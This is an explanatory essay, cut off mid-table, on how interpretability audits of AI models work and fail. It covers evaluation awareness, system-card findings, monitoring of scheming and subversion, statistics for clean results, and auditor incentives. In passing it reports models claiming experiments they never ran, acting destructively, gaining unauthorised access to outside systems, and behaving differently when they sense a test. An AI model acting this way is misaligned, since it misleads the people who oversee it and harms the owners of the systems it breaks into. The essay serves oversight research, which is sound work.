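# Interpretability Audits of AI Models: How to Ensure They Are Done and Done Correctly

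## What an interpretability audit is and how a careful one can still be wrong

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings to check a stated claim about its safety, for example that the model has no hidden goal. The auditors are people who did not build the model, or a separate team inside the developer, the company that trained it. Audits are mainly done on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The behaviour of such a model comes from billions of numerical weights set during training rather than from code written line by line, so the developer has to find out afterwards what the model has learned.

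*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically against existing standards. Accountants have such standards, but AI auditors mostly do not. Krywko's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that there is still no standard for what a rigorous audit of the most advanced models involves. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders give internal audits little credit, partly because companies rarely share the results. This distrust is a particular problem for interpretability audits because they need white-box access, which is the ability to read and alter a model's weights and the numbers it computes along the way. Developers always have this access, but outsiders have to negotiate for it. With black-box access, an auditor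 can only send inputs and read outputs.

### Reading and altering activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations at that layer. We call one such list the vector h.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from h. The auditor collects activations from replies labeled, for example, honest or dishonest, and fits a direction w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for one kind and low for the other. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found such directions for implicit inferences about the user in several open-weight chatbots (models whose weights anyone can download). A high score shows only that the information is present. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know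 It?*, a small individual project on a model with three billion weights, probes could separate four age groups of users, yet the model did little to acknowledge the user's age or act on it.

Probes find only what the auditor thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not require the auditor to choose concepts in advance. This second network rewrites h as a much longer list of features f, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds h from f. In a common form, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how strongly training penalises using many features. People, or another model, then read the texts on which a feature is active and guess at a label, such as "flattery" or "legal language".

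Circuit tracing records how features in a model's earlier layers strengthen or weaken features in later layers, and how those in turn affect the next word. This produces a diagram of how the model got from one particular input to its output. Researchers usually trace a simplified version of the model because the original is too complex to trace directly.

Steering means changing a model's activations h while it runs. The auditor adds a multiple of a direction v, so that h becomes h + αv, and checks whether the output changes. If v represents "this is a test", a negative α gives some idea of how the model would act without that signal. Steering can show a causal effect, whereas a probe shows only a correlation, but a large α may push the network into states it would never reach in use.

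### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Apollo Research, an outside auditing organisation, argues in its statement of purpose, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, that explaining a model's mechanism gives better guarantees about its behaviour on both tested and untested inputs. The same output can also have different causes. Anthropic reported in the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which calls for a different fix than if it had not known the rule.

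A careful audit can also be wrong because a test can alter what it measures. Models pick up signs that they are being evaluated, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in August 2026, examines the related question of whether models adapt to who the user appears to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can include the account holder's email address in the model's input. They kept the tasks fixed and varied the user's identity across four groups of 70: well-known AI people, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans as a baseline. For each of the 280 identities, Claude completed 100 items per task. It predicted its own conduct in dilemmas, estimated its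 chances on hard exam questions, graded answers and handled borderline requests.

With well-known AI people, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, that confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread for ordinary users, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Other models showed the effect too. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary Gmail users, and for 16 of them the drop remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

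In the main run, a judge model found that the written reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials and a possible evaluation in only 1.5%. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for the Claude Sonnet models, so the true rates could be higher. In the comparison across models, the older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning traces. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, but the shifts in behaviour remained.

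Zhong and colleagues saw nothing obviously harmful in the scenarios they tried. But many alignment tests use invented names and companies, and an auditor who logs in from a safety organisation's address is not an ordinary user. Researchers disagree about what to do about this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model when it does not "think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of ordinary use do not let anyone anticipate new problems.

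White-box access only partly solves the problem of models recognizing tests, because activations recorded during a test may also differ from those in ordinary use. The activations may contain signs that the model recognized the test even when its text doesn't mention it, and steering may then show whether that recognition changed its behavior.

### One audit from start to finish

Anthropic publishes some of its white-box work in system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers two products with identical weights and different safeguards. The white-box part takes up four of more than 200 pages and is meant to check the rest of the alignment assessment. A sufficiently clever model might hide its intent from behavioural tests, so the company looked for intent without relying on the model's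 written reasoning.

Anthropic did this work itself, with a good deal of help from Claude. A Claude-based agent read transcripts, the records of a model's conversations and actions, that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) and built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation vector into a passage of English, the other turns the passage back into a vector, and training rewards the pair when the second vector resembles the first. The agent searched for places where the English added to or contradicted what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns. Each behaviour was rated on a five-point scale for how much the decoded state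 revealed about the model's motives, and people reviewed the groups and the flagged cases.

Anthropic lists ten patterns. In one coding session, the model could not run code, yet when comparing two strategies for a computer opponent it wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The readout decoded from its activations at those words included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". An attentive reader could have caught the false claim from the transcript alone, but the readout adds evidence that it was not an innocent mix-up. In another case, the model behaved well, repeatedly pointing a dependent user back towards friends and a therapist over many simulated months. Nothing in the conversation mentioned graders, but the readouts included a phrase referring to it as a "reward-model scoring example", and much later the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning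 whether the whole scenario was a test. In a third, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the readouts suggested that it had decided before it began reasoning.

Anthropic concluded that these issues were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

This evidence has two limits. First, most results in the card come from the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training), but every activation in the white-box part came from an early one. Anthropic discloses this, but later training may have removed some of the ten patterns or added others. Second, the transcripts were analysed because monitoring had flagged them, so a problem that left no trace in behaviour, which is the kind white-box work is best suited to find, was unlikely to be included.

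An outsider can check very little of the rest. The list of patterns has no counts, so readers can't tell a habit from a one-off, and "significant" has no stated threshold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished autoencoders for popular open models, but using such a tool on Mythos 5.1 requires access to its activations. Claude also did the investigating and sorting, with an instrument that starts as copies of the model it explains. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, argues that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

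By November Anthropic was publishing numbers on test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of the automated behavioural audit and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are an improvement on a list of anecdotes. But cheema finds little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on those choices, and without one a reader cannot tell whether the behavioural results make the model look better than it is.

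### How honest audits fail

All of these gaps can occur even when everyone involved is honest and wants the right answer. A developer handing over a doctored model, or a model gaming the probe, is a different problem and requires verification against an opponent. Good intentions are a weak remedy for honest failures because an audit that misses a problem produces the same clean report as an audit of a model without one, so nothing in the report prompts a sincere analyst to look again. Good intentions also do not remove social pressure. Apollo Research warns that even in well-intentioned labs, internal auditors may show anticipatory obedience, or be lenient because they do not want to seem to slow their colleagues down.

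Sometimes an audit never happens, or the release date cuts it short. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had black-box access to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, for 10 business days. It tested whether the model would speed up AI research and expressly did not assess alignment. The work was useful, but it left the question of hidden goals to the developer. Whoever commissions an audit should catch this kind of omission before the release date is set, by specifying which claim the audit will test, how many days it will last, what access the auditors will have, and what happens if they don't finish.

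Haste also damages work that does get done. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents for the search because of the volume and its wish to disclose quickly, and that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation, and found a fourth incident. A far wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, then found no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic was reviewing transcripts, not activations, but an interpretability team can make the same mistake when choosing which inputs to examine. The obvious safeguard is to make a full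 inventory of the material before the search starts.

Auditors may also examine the wrong model, such as an early snapshot. This can also happen with Fable 5.1, because its safety classifiers can hand a conversation over to a different model. In Anthropic's tests, blocked requests about hacking went to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked requests about biology went to Claude Opus 5, with minor regressions on several measures of behaviour. An audit of Fable's weights therefore doesn't cover every model that may answer a Fable user. Auditors can easily catch this at the start of the technical work by recording which weights and configuration they received and comparing them with what the developer means to release.

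The tool used in an audit can also be a source of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their training does not explicitly push the explanations towards being faithful. It rewards reconstruction, and a passage of English could help to rebuild a vector while getting details wrong. They also found that the explanations grew more informative during training in three models, and they corroborated their case studies with independent methods. These findings are a good reason to use the tool, but auditors still need to test it on the model at hand. This testing belongs before the audit, on models with a planted problem (a flaw that someone trained in on purpose) and on models with nothing to find.

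An analyst with the right model and a sound tool can still go wrong by stopping at the first welcome answer. In one of the ten patterns in the Mythos 5.1 card, the model complied with a request it should have refused, while the readouts indicated that it took the environment to be fake. An analyst who concludes that the model would have refused a real request, and stops there, misses that such a model is still dangerous if it can mistake a real setting for a fake one. In all four cybersecurity incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The remedy belongs in the analysis stage, where the analyst writes down in advance which results would count against the claim, and a second person with no attachment to the first answer works through the same data.

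An audit can also go wrong at the last stage, the write-up, even if every sentence in it is true. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports in one paragraph that outside evaluators including METR tested the model and that it is the strongest performer so far on the company's own alignment test. A hurried reader will take the outside testing as support for the alignment result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model similarly reports that external testing agreed with the company's finding on AI research, then in the next sentence rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Qualifications also get lost as results pass from one judgement to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment as one ground for claiming that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely, and that claim contributes to an overall judgement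 of risk. A caveat about the model snapshot tested has to be repeated at both steps to reach whoever decides on a release.

Audit reports can also contain simple mistakes. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose summary had given alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section gave it as "very low". The card had also described a grading change that the published runs did not include. The first error overstated the risk, which suggests that nobody was trying to mislead readers. Someone who did not write the report can catch such errors in the final draft by tracing each sentence of the summary back to a result, a method and a checkpoint. A reader outside the company can do part of this after publication. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with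 cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are but does not test the models.

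## Stating the claim and what a clean result is worth

Nobody can audit the statement "the model is safe", because no result would show it to be false. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 forum post about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies usually don't explain why their test results indicate safety. Without that explanation, an outsider can check the numbers but can't tell whether they support the conclusion.

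A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause some specified harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside assessments around such claims, which the developer states and the evaluators try to verify or falsify.

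"The model has no hidden goal" is narrower than "the model is safe", but still too vague to refute. A usable version might be: "In coding tasks on the company's servers, this checkpoint tampers with its monitoring in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, even when we suppress its internal representation of being tested." This specifies a model, a setting, a behaviour, a rate and an intervention on the activations, so the developer and the auditors can agree beforehand on what would count against it. Because the claim is so narrow, a model that passes might still tamper with its monitoring in other kinds of work, and the auditors should say so.

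### Presence and absence

One good demonstration is enough to establish that something is present in a model, such as a record of the user's age. Most safety claims are that something is absent, which is much harder to support. One clear example of a hidden goal refutes the claim that a model has none, but failing to find one doesn't prove that claim. The probe may have missed the goal, the auditor may have looked at the wrong layer, or none of the inputs may have triggered it.

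Statisticians have the same problem. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it. One reason, according to *Statistical significance and its critics*, is that a test may have little chance of detecting a meaningful effect even when one exists. So an auditor who found nothing also has to report how likely the method was to find something if it was there.

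A simple formula gives the highest rate of a behaviour that is compatible with a clean sample. Suppose the behaviour occurs in a proportion r of conversations and an auditor examines n of them at random. The chance of seeing no cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. *Missing data as data* presents this "rule of three" as a way to judge how far absence of evidence is evidence of absence. By this rule, 3,000 clean conversations are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 cases a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations. If the detector catches only a share d of real cases, the limit rises to 3/(dn), so an auditor whose detector catches 60% of cases needs 5,000 conversations to support the same claim. The sample also has to come from the conditions that the claim covers. Test prompts are a poor sample of ordinary use if the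 model detects that they are tests.

Halsey includes equivalence tests among the methods that can support a claim of absence. The auditor first fixes the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything that large. Suppose that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested raises its rate of misconduct by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7. If everyone agreed beforehand that a rise below 1 point was unimportant, this result supports the claim that awareness makes no important difference. An interval from −2 to 2.4 would also be statistically non-significant, but it would not support the claim because it includes rises above 1 point.

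In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue goals of their own, and saw no unprompted scheming. When prompts encouraged agency or supplied a hidden goal, the models sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage. The study therefore supports a claim of no scheming only for unprompted behaviour in that setting.

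### Apollo Research's four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published in October, narrows scheming to subversion, meaning any attempt by a model to undermine the measures that keep it, or the models that succeed it, aligned and under control. According to Apollo, developers must be able to make four claims with confidence if they are to continue safely:

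- Training did not create an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment, when the developer's own staff were using it.
- Subversive reasoning would be detected.

Auditors may learn little from the finished model about what training rewarded. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a propensity to scheme may spike partway through training and no longer be visible by the final checkpoint. Auditors therefore need intermediate checkpoints. They also need the training episodes, because a model that games an auditor's test was not necessarily rewarded for gaming in training. An auditor could use model internals to refute the claim about training by running real training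 episodes through the checkpoint that produced them and looking for subversive intentions with a probe or a natural language autoencoder. If episodes with that signal earned more reward than comparable episodes without it, training was favouring subversion. Apollo Research also wants a record of how the developer responded to warning signs, because a developer that repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning may teach the model to hide what it thinks.

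Auditors can refute the claim about evaluations by finding a case of subversion or by showing that the evaluations were weak. Examining a model's internals is especially useful for showing that evaluations were weak. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. When Anthropic inhibited the related representations, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased to some extent. In a similar experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 instead of its activations. When they removed the model's thoughts about being evaluated, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. If an intervention like this pushed a new model's rate of subversion above the agreed limit, the claim would fail.

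A single attempt would refute the claim about internal deployment. Logs are the main evidence, but internals help when a log is ambiguous. If a model switched off a monitor, an auditor with the full transcript and the exact weights can recompute the activations and check for signs that the model understood what it was doing. The auditor can't do this without a record, so "never" can only cover the use that the developer logged. Late testing can't replace missing records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing models, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

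Unlike the other claims, the claim about detection asserts that something is present, a working detector. Auditors can test it directly by feeding the detector examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many it catches. If the monitor reads only the model's written reasoning, the claim would be refuted by activations that revealed a subversive plan missing from that reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust the written reasoning. But Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon sometimes treated its reasoning as having an audience, and once greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. If the detector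 is unreliable, finding nothing in evaluations or deployment logs is weak evidence too.

Apollo is now examining slightly reworded versions of these claims in a pilot inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's version, in which strong evaluations "do not elicit subversion" and the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable". A model that recognised every test could satisfy the first claim even if it were prone to subversion. The second could hold if only an expert with the right tool could detect the reasoning, and the monitor in daily use would miss it.

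### How much a clean result should reassure

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean result, meaning an audit report that found no problem, should lower the estimated chance of one. The answer depends on the chance of a problem before the audit (p), the audit's sensitivity (s, the share of real problems it finds) and its false-positive rate (f, the share of sound models in which it reports a problem):

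P(problem | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If p = 10% and f = 5%, then 900 of every 1,000 models are sound, and the audit clears 855 of them. The other 100 have a problem. With a sensitivity of 60%, the audit clears 40 of these, so the chance that a cleared model has a problem is 40/895, or about 4.5%. With a sensitivity of 95%, it clears only 5, and the chance falls to 5/860, or about 0.6%.

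There may also be a 20% chance that the audit wasn't carried out properly and came back clean whatever the truth, perhaps because a script failed silently and flagged nothing. In that case, 200 of the 1,000 models get no real audit, and 20 of those have a problem. Among the other 800, the 60% tool misses 32 problems and the 95% tool misses 4. With either tool, 864 sound models get a clean result, counting both real and failed audits. The chance of a problem after a clean result is then 52/916, or about 5.7%, with the weaker tool and 24/888, or about 2.7%, with the stronger one.

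| Sensitivity | Chance of a problem if the audit was certainly done | Chance if there is a 20% risk that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 2.3% |

The better the tool, the more an audit's value depends on proof that someone did the work. Doubt about whether the work was done raises the remaining risk by about a quarter with the weaker tool but more than quadruples it with the stronger one, where 20 of the 24 missed problems come from audits that did not really happen. Replacing the stronger tool with a perfect one would lower the remaining risk only from 2.7% to 2.3%. Cutting the chance of an empty audit from 20% to 5% instead would lower it to 1.1%.

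Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same point about estimates of catastrophic risk. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe X only on the assumption that the argument A behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens in that case, the risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. They accept that nobody can remove this doubt entirely, but a second, independent argument reduces it. A second audit team would reduce it too, if it did not share the first team's mistakes.

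The inputs to the audit calculation are illustrative. Auditors can estimate sensitivity by planting problems in test models, but the 10% and the 20% are guesses. For comparison, Ord and colleagues cite a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and transcription errors. Few such errors would turn a real finding into a clean report, but they suggest that careful people make mistakes often enough to include in the calculation.

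Sometimes a good result should barely change the estimated chance of a problem. In September 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned being evaluated in 41–51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A misaligned model that recognised the tests could easily have produced the same scores, so by Bayes' rule they should lower the estimate very little.

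### Fixing the analysis in advance

A measured sensitivity applies only to the exact procedure that was tested. Suppose an analyst has three versions of an analysis, with different layers or thresholds, each with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. After seeing the results, the analyst finds what seems a good reason to trust whichever version came back clean. If the versions err independently, a real problem is reported only when all three detect it, which happens 22% of the time. With the same 10% prior, the chance of a problem after a clean result is 8%. Real versions would share many of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but choosing a version this way always makes a clean result worth less.

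Preregistration means choosing the claim, data, thresholds and stopping rule (what ends the analysis) before anyone sees the data, and filing the plan somewhere that time-stamps it. Without a stopping rule, an analyst tends to keep looking until a welcome answer appears. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting an exploratory finding as a confirmatory one leads to overconfidence, whether or not the researcher intends it.

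The best-known evidence that advance registration changes results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, but all of the later ones were, which required investigators to declare their main outcome in advance.

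This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot establish cause. They also report that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome, which is harder to explain away. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success.

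Studies that avoid the before-and-after problem give weaker support. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials of similar treatments published from 2006 onwards. Trials without advance registration tended to show larger benefits. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.81 (a value below 1 means a larger effect in those trials), but the 95% interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so chance could explain the difference. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new cancer drugs, found that registered trials favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones. Registration probably helps, but how much is uncertain. Timing is a practical weakness. Of the 225 registered trials in the Dechartres sample, investigators had registered only 74 before starting them. An audit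 plan submitted after the first results gives little protection.

### Exploring first, confirming on fresh data

Interpretability researchers can reasonably object that their work is exploratory. An auditor often doesn't know which features a model has, let alone which ones matter, before looking. The ten patterns in the Mythos 5.1 system card came from sorting through decoded activations, and probably no one could have listed them beforehand. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the related worry that supervisors in language processing may steer students away from exploratory work if preregistration becomes a badge of honour. The danger in an audit is that people run the planned checks and ignore something alarming that they hadn't planned for.

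The usual reply is to do both exploration and testing, and keep them separate. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) accepts that exploration needs no preregistration. Patterns that turn up become hypotheses, which a later study tests under a fixed plan. *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) points out that a plan doesn't forbid further exploration. In an audit, the team can set aside part of the transcripts before anyone reads them, explore the rest freely, write down a rule for what counts as a problem, and apply it once to the reserved part. They should divide the transcripts by scenario, because the reserved part isn't a fresh test if it contains near-copies of tasks they have already explored.

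*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues against the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research. If "confirmatory" means preregistered, it is circular to say that preregistration makes results more credible by making them confirmatory. If the word refers to when a researcher thought of the hypothesis, it describes the researcher's state of mind and not the strength of the evidence. This is a good argument against relying on labels, but most of it doesn't apply to results tested on fresh data. A threshold tuned on 500 transcripts will tend to fit those transcripts better than new ones, whatever the analyst had in mind.

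*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison relevant to whether planning stifles originality. In it, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports, which journals review before the results exist, and 57 ordinary papers in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The comparison couldn't include any studies that people never attempted because a plan was too hard to write.

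An auditor who finds a serious problem while exploring should report it immediately, labelled as exploratory, without waiting for a second round. Exploration that finds nothing deserves much less weight, unless the auditors know how often the same kind of search detects a problem that exists.

### What to put in the plan

A plan for the claim about tampering with monitoring could look like this:

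| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Fewer than 1 run in 1,000 involves tampering, in coding tasks on the company's servers, with the representation of being tested suppressed |
| Model | The exact checkpoint, system instructions and safeguards |
| Data | 5,000 runs on tasks drawn at random from staff use, with a separate set for exploration |
| Tools | The steering direction and its strength; a detector that catches 60% of known cases |
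| Threshold | The detector score above which two people read the run |
| Decision rule | No confirmed case supports the claim; seven or more refute it; one to six are inconclusive |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 5,000 runs; if the deadline comes first, report the audit as unfinished |
| Proof of work | A log of every run, plus known cases of tampering mixed in to show that the detector was running |

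The decision rule follows from the numbers above it. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the detector would catch three cases on average in 5,000 runs. It would catch none about 5% of the time, and seven or more about 3% of the time. A developer waiting to release a model will not welcome an inconclusive result, so both sides should agree beforehand who decides on more runs and who pays for them. The auditors should describe every confirmed case in the report, whatever the total.

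The auditors should deposit their plan with a third party before they receive any data. Publishing it straight away could expose the test tasks, which might then end up in training data. They could publish only a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file) at first and release the plan with the final report, so that readers can check that nobody altered it in between. If the plan changes, for instance because a tool doesn't work on the model, the auditors should record the change, the date, the reason and whether they had already seen any results.

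## Choosing and paying the auditors

Even with a plan fixed in advance, auditors still have to make many judgements, such as what to call a feature and whether a borderline run counts as tampering. At present the developer usually chooses the auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluations of the leading developers mostly happen when the company invites them or pays for them. Either way, the company controls the terms.

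### How an honest auditor comes to lean

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, tried to explain why American accountants had approved misleading company accounts in the scandals of the early 2000s. They argued that pressure gradually sways auditors' judgment without their noticing, and that few ever decide to deceive anyone. They called this process "moral seduction". People tend to accept a conclusion they want if the evidence permits it, but accept an unwelcome one only if the evidence compels them to. And an auditor who let a doubtful item through last year will find it awkward to object to the same item this year.

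Interpretability leaves room for an auditor's interests to bias their judgment. Suppose that one feature in a sparse autoencoder is active when the model lies and also when it writes fiction. The auditor could label it "deception" or "role-play". Both labels fit the data, but only "deception" might delay a release. An auditor has a reason to prefer "role-play" if their firm hopes for another contract, or if they have friends on the developer's staff or would like to work there. They may also sincerely think it the better label.

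*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors from a large US firm judged ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. Imagining the role was enough to shift their judgement, even with no real client or fee at stake. Real clients would probably have more influence, although real auditors also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

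Letting developers choose their auditors can make audits less reliable even if no auditor favours its clients. In the earlier example, 10% of models have a problem and auditors wrongly report one in 5% of sound models. Suppose there are two audit firms, a strict one that finds 80% of real problems and a lenient one that finds 40%, only because they read ambiguous evidence differently. If they share the work equally, the average sensitivity is 60% and a cleared model has a 4.5% chance of having a problem. If every developer learns which firm is lenient and hires it, the chance rises to 6.6%.

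Credit ratings went wrong in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues use this history to warn against letting AI developers pick and pay their evaluators.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing these arrangements changes what auditors report comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

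The sample was 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 with the old system. For plants under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random, so the plant had no say.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the report said.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
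- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just under the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported more accurately under the new rules than under the old ones. This suggests that the rules caused the improvement, rather than differences in the auditors' character or skill.

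The new audit rules also led plants to pollute less. Plants under the rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The experiment tested the measures together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Most of the effect might have come from random assignment, the fixed fee, or the auditors' knowledge that someone might measure again. Comparing the two years gives only a hint about the effect of the accuracy bonus, because by the second year the auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were real. A government that copied only the central pool could not count on any fall, let alone one of 80%.

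There are two further reasons for caution in applying the result to AI. First, much of the misreporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since honest error does not usually produce readings just under the limit. The experiment therefore shows that auditors respond to incentives, but is weaker evidence about unconscious bias. Second, an inspector can check a pollution reading by putting another instrument in the same chimney, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for hidden goals. Whoever checks an interpretability audit therefore has to plant problems with known answers or have a second team repeat the analysis.

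### Who could pay instead

Each way of paying for an audit solves some problems and leaves or creates others.

| Source of money | What it buys | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
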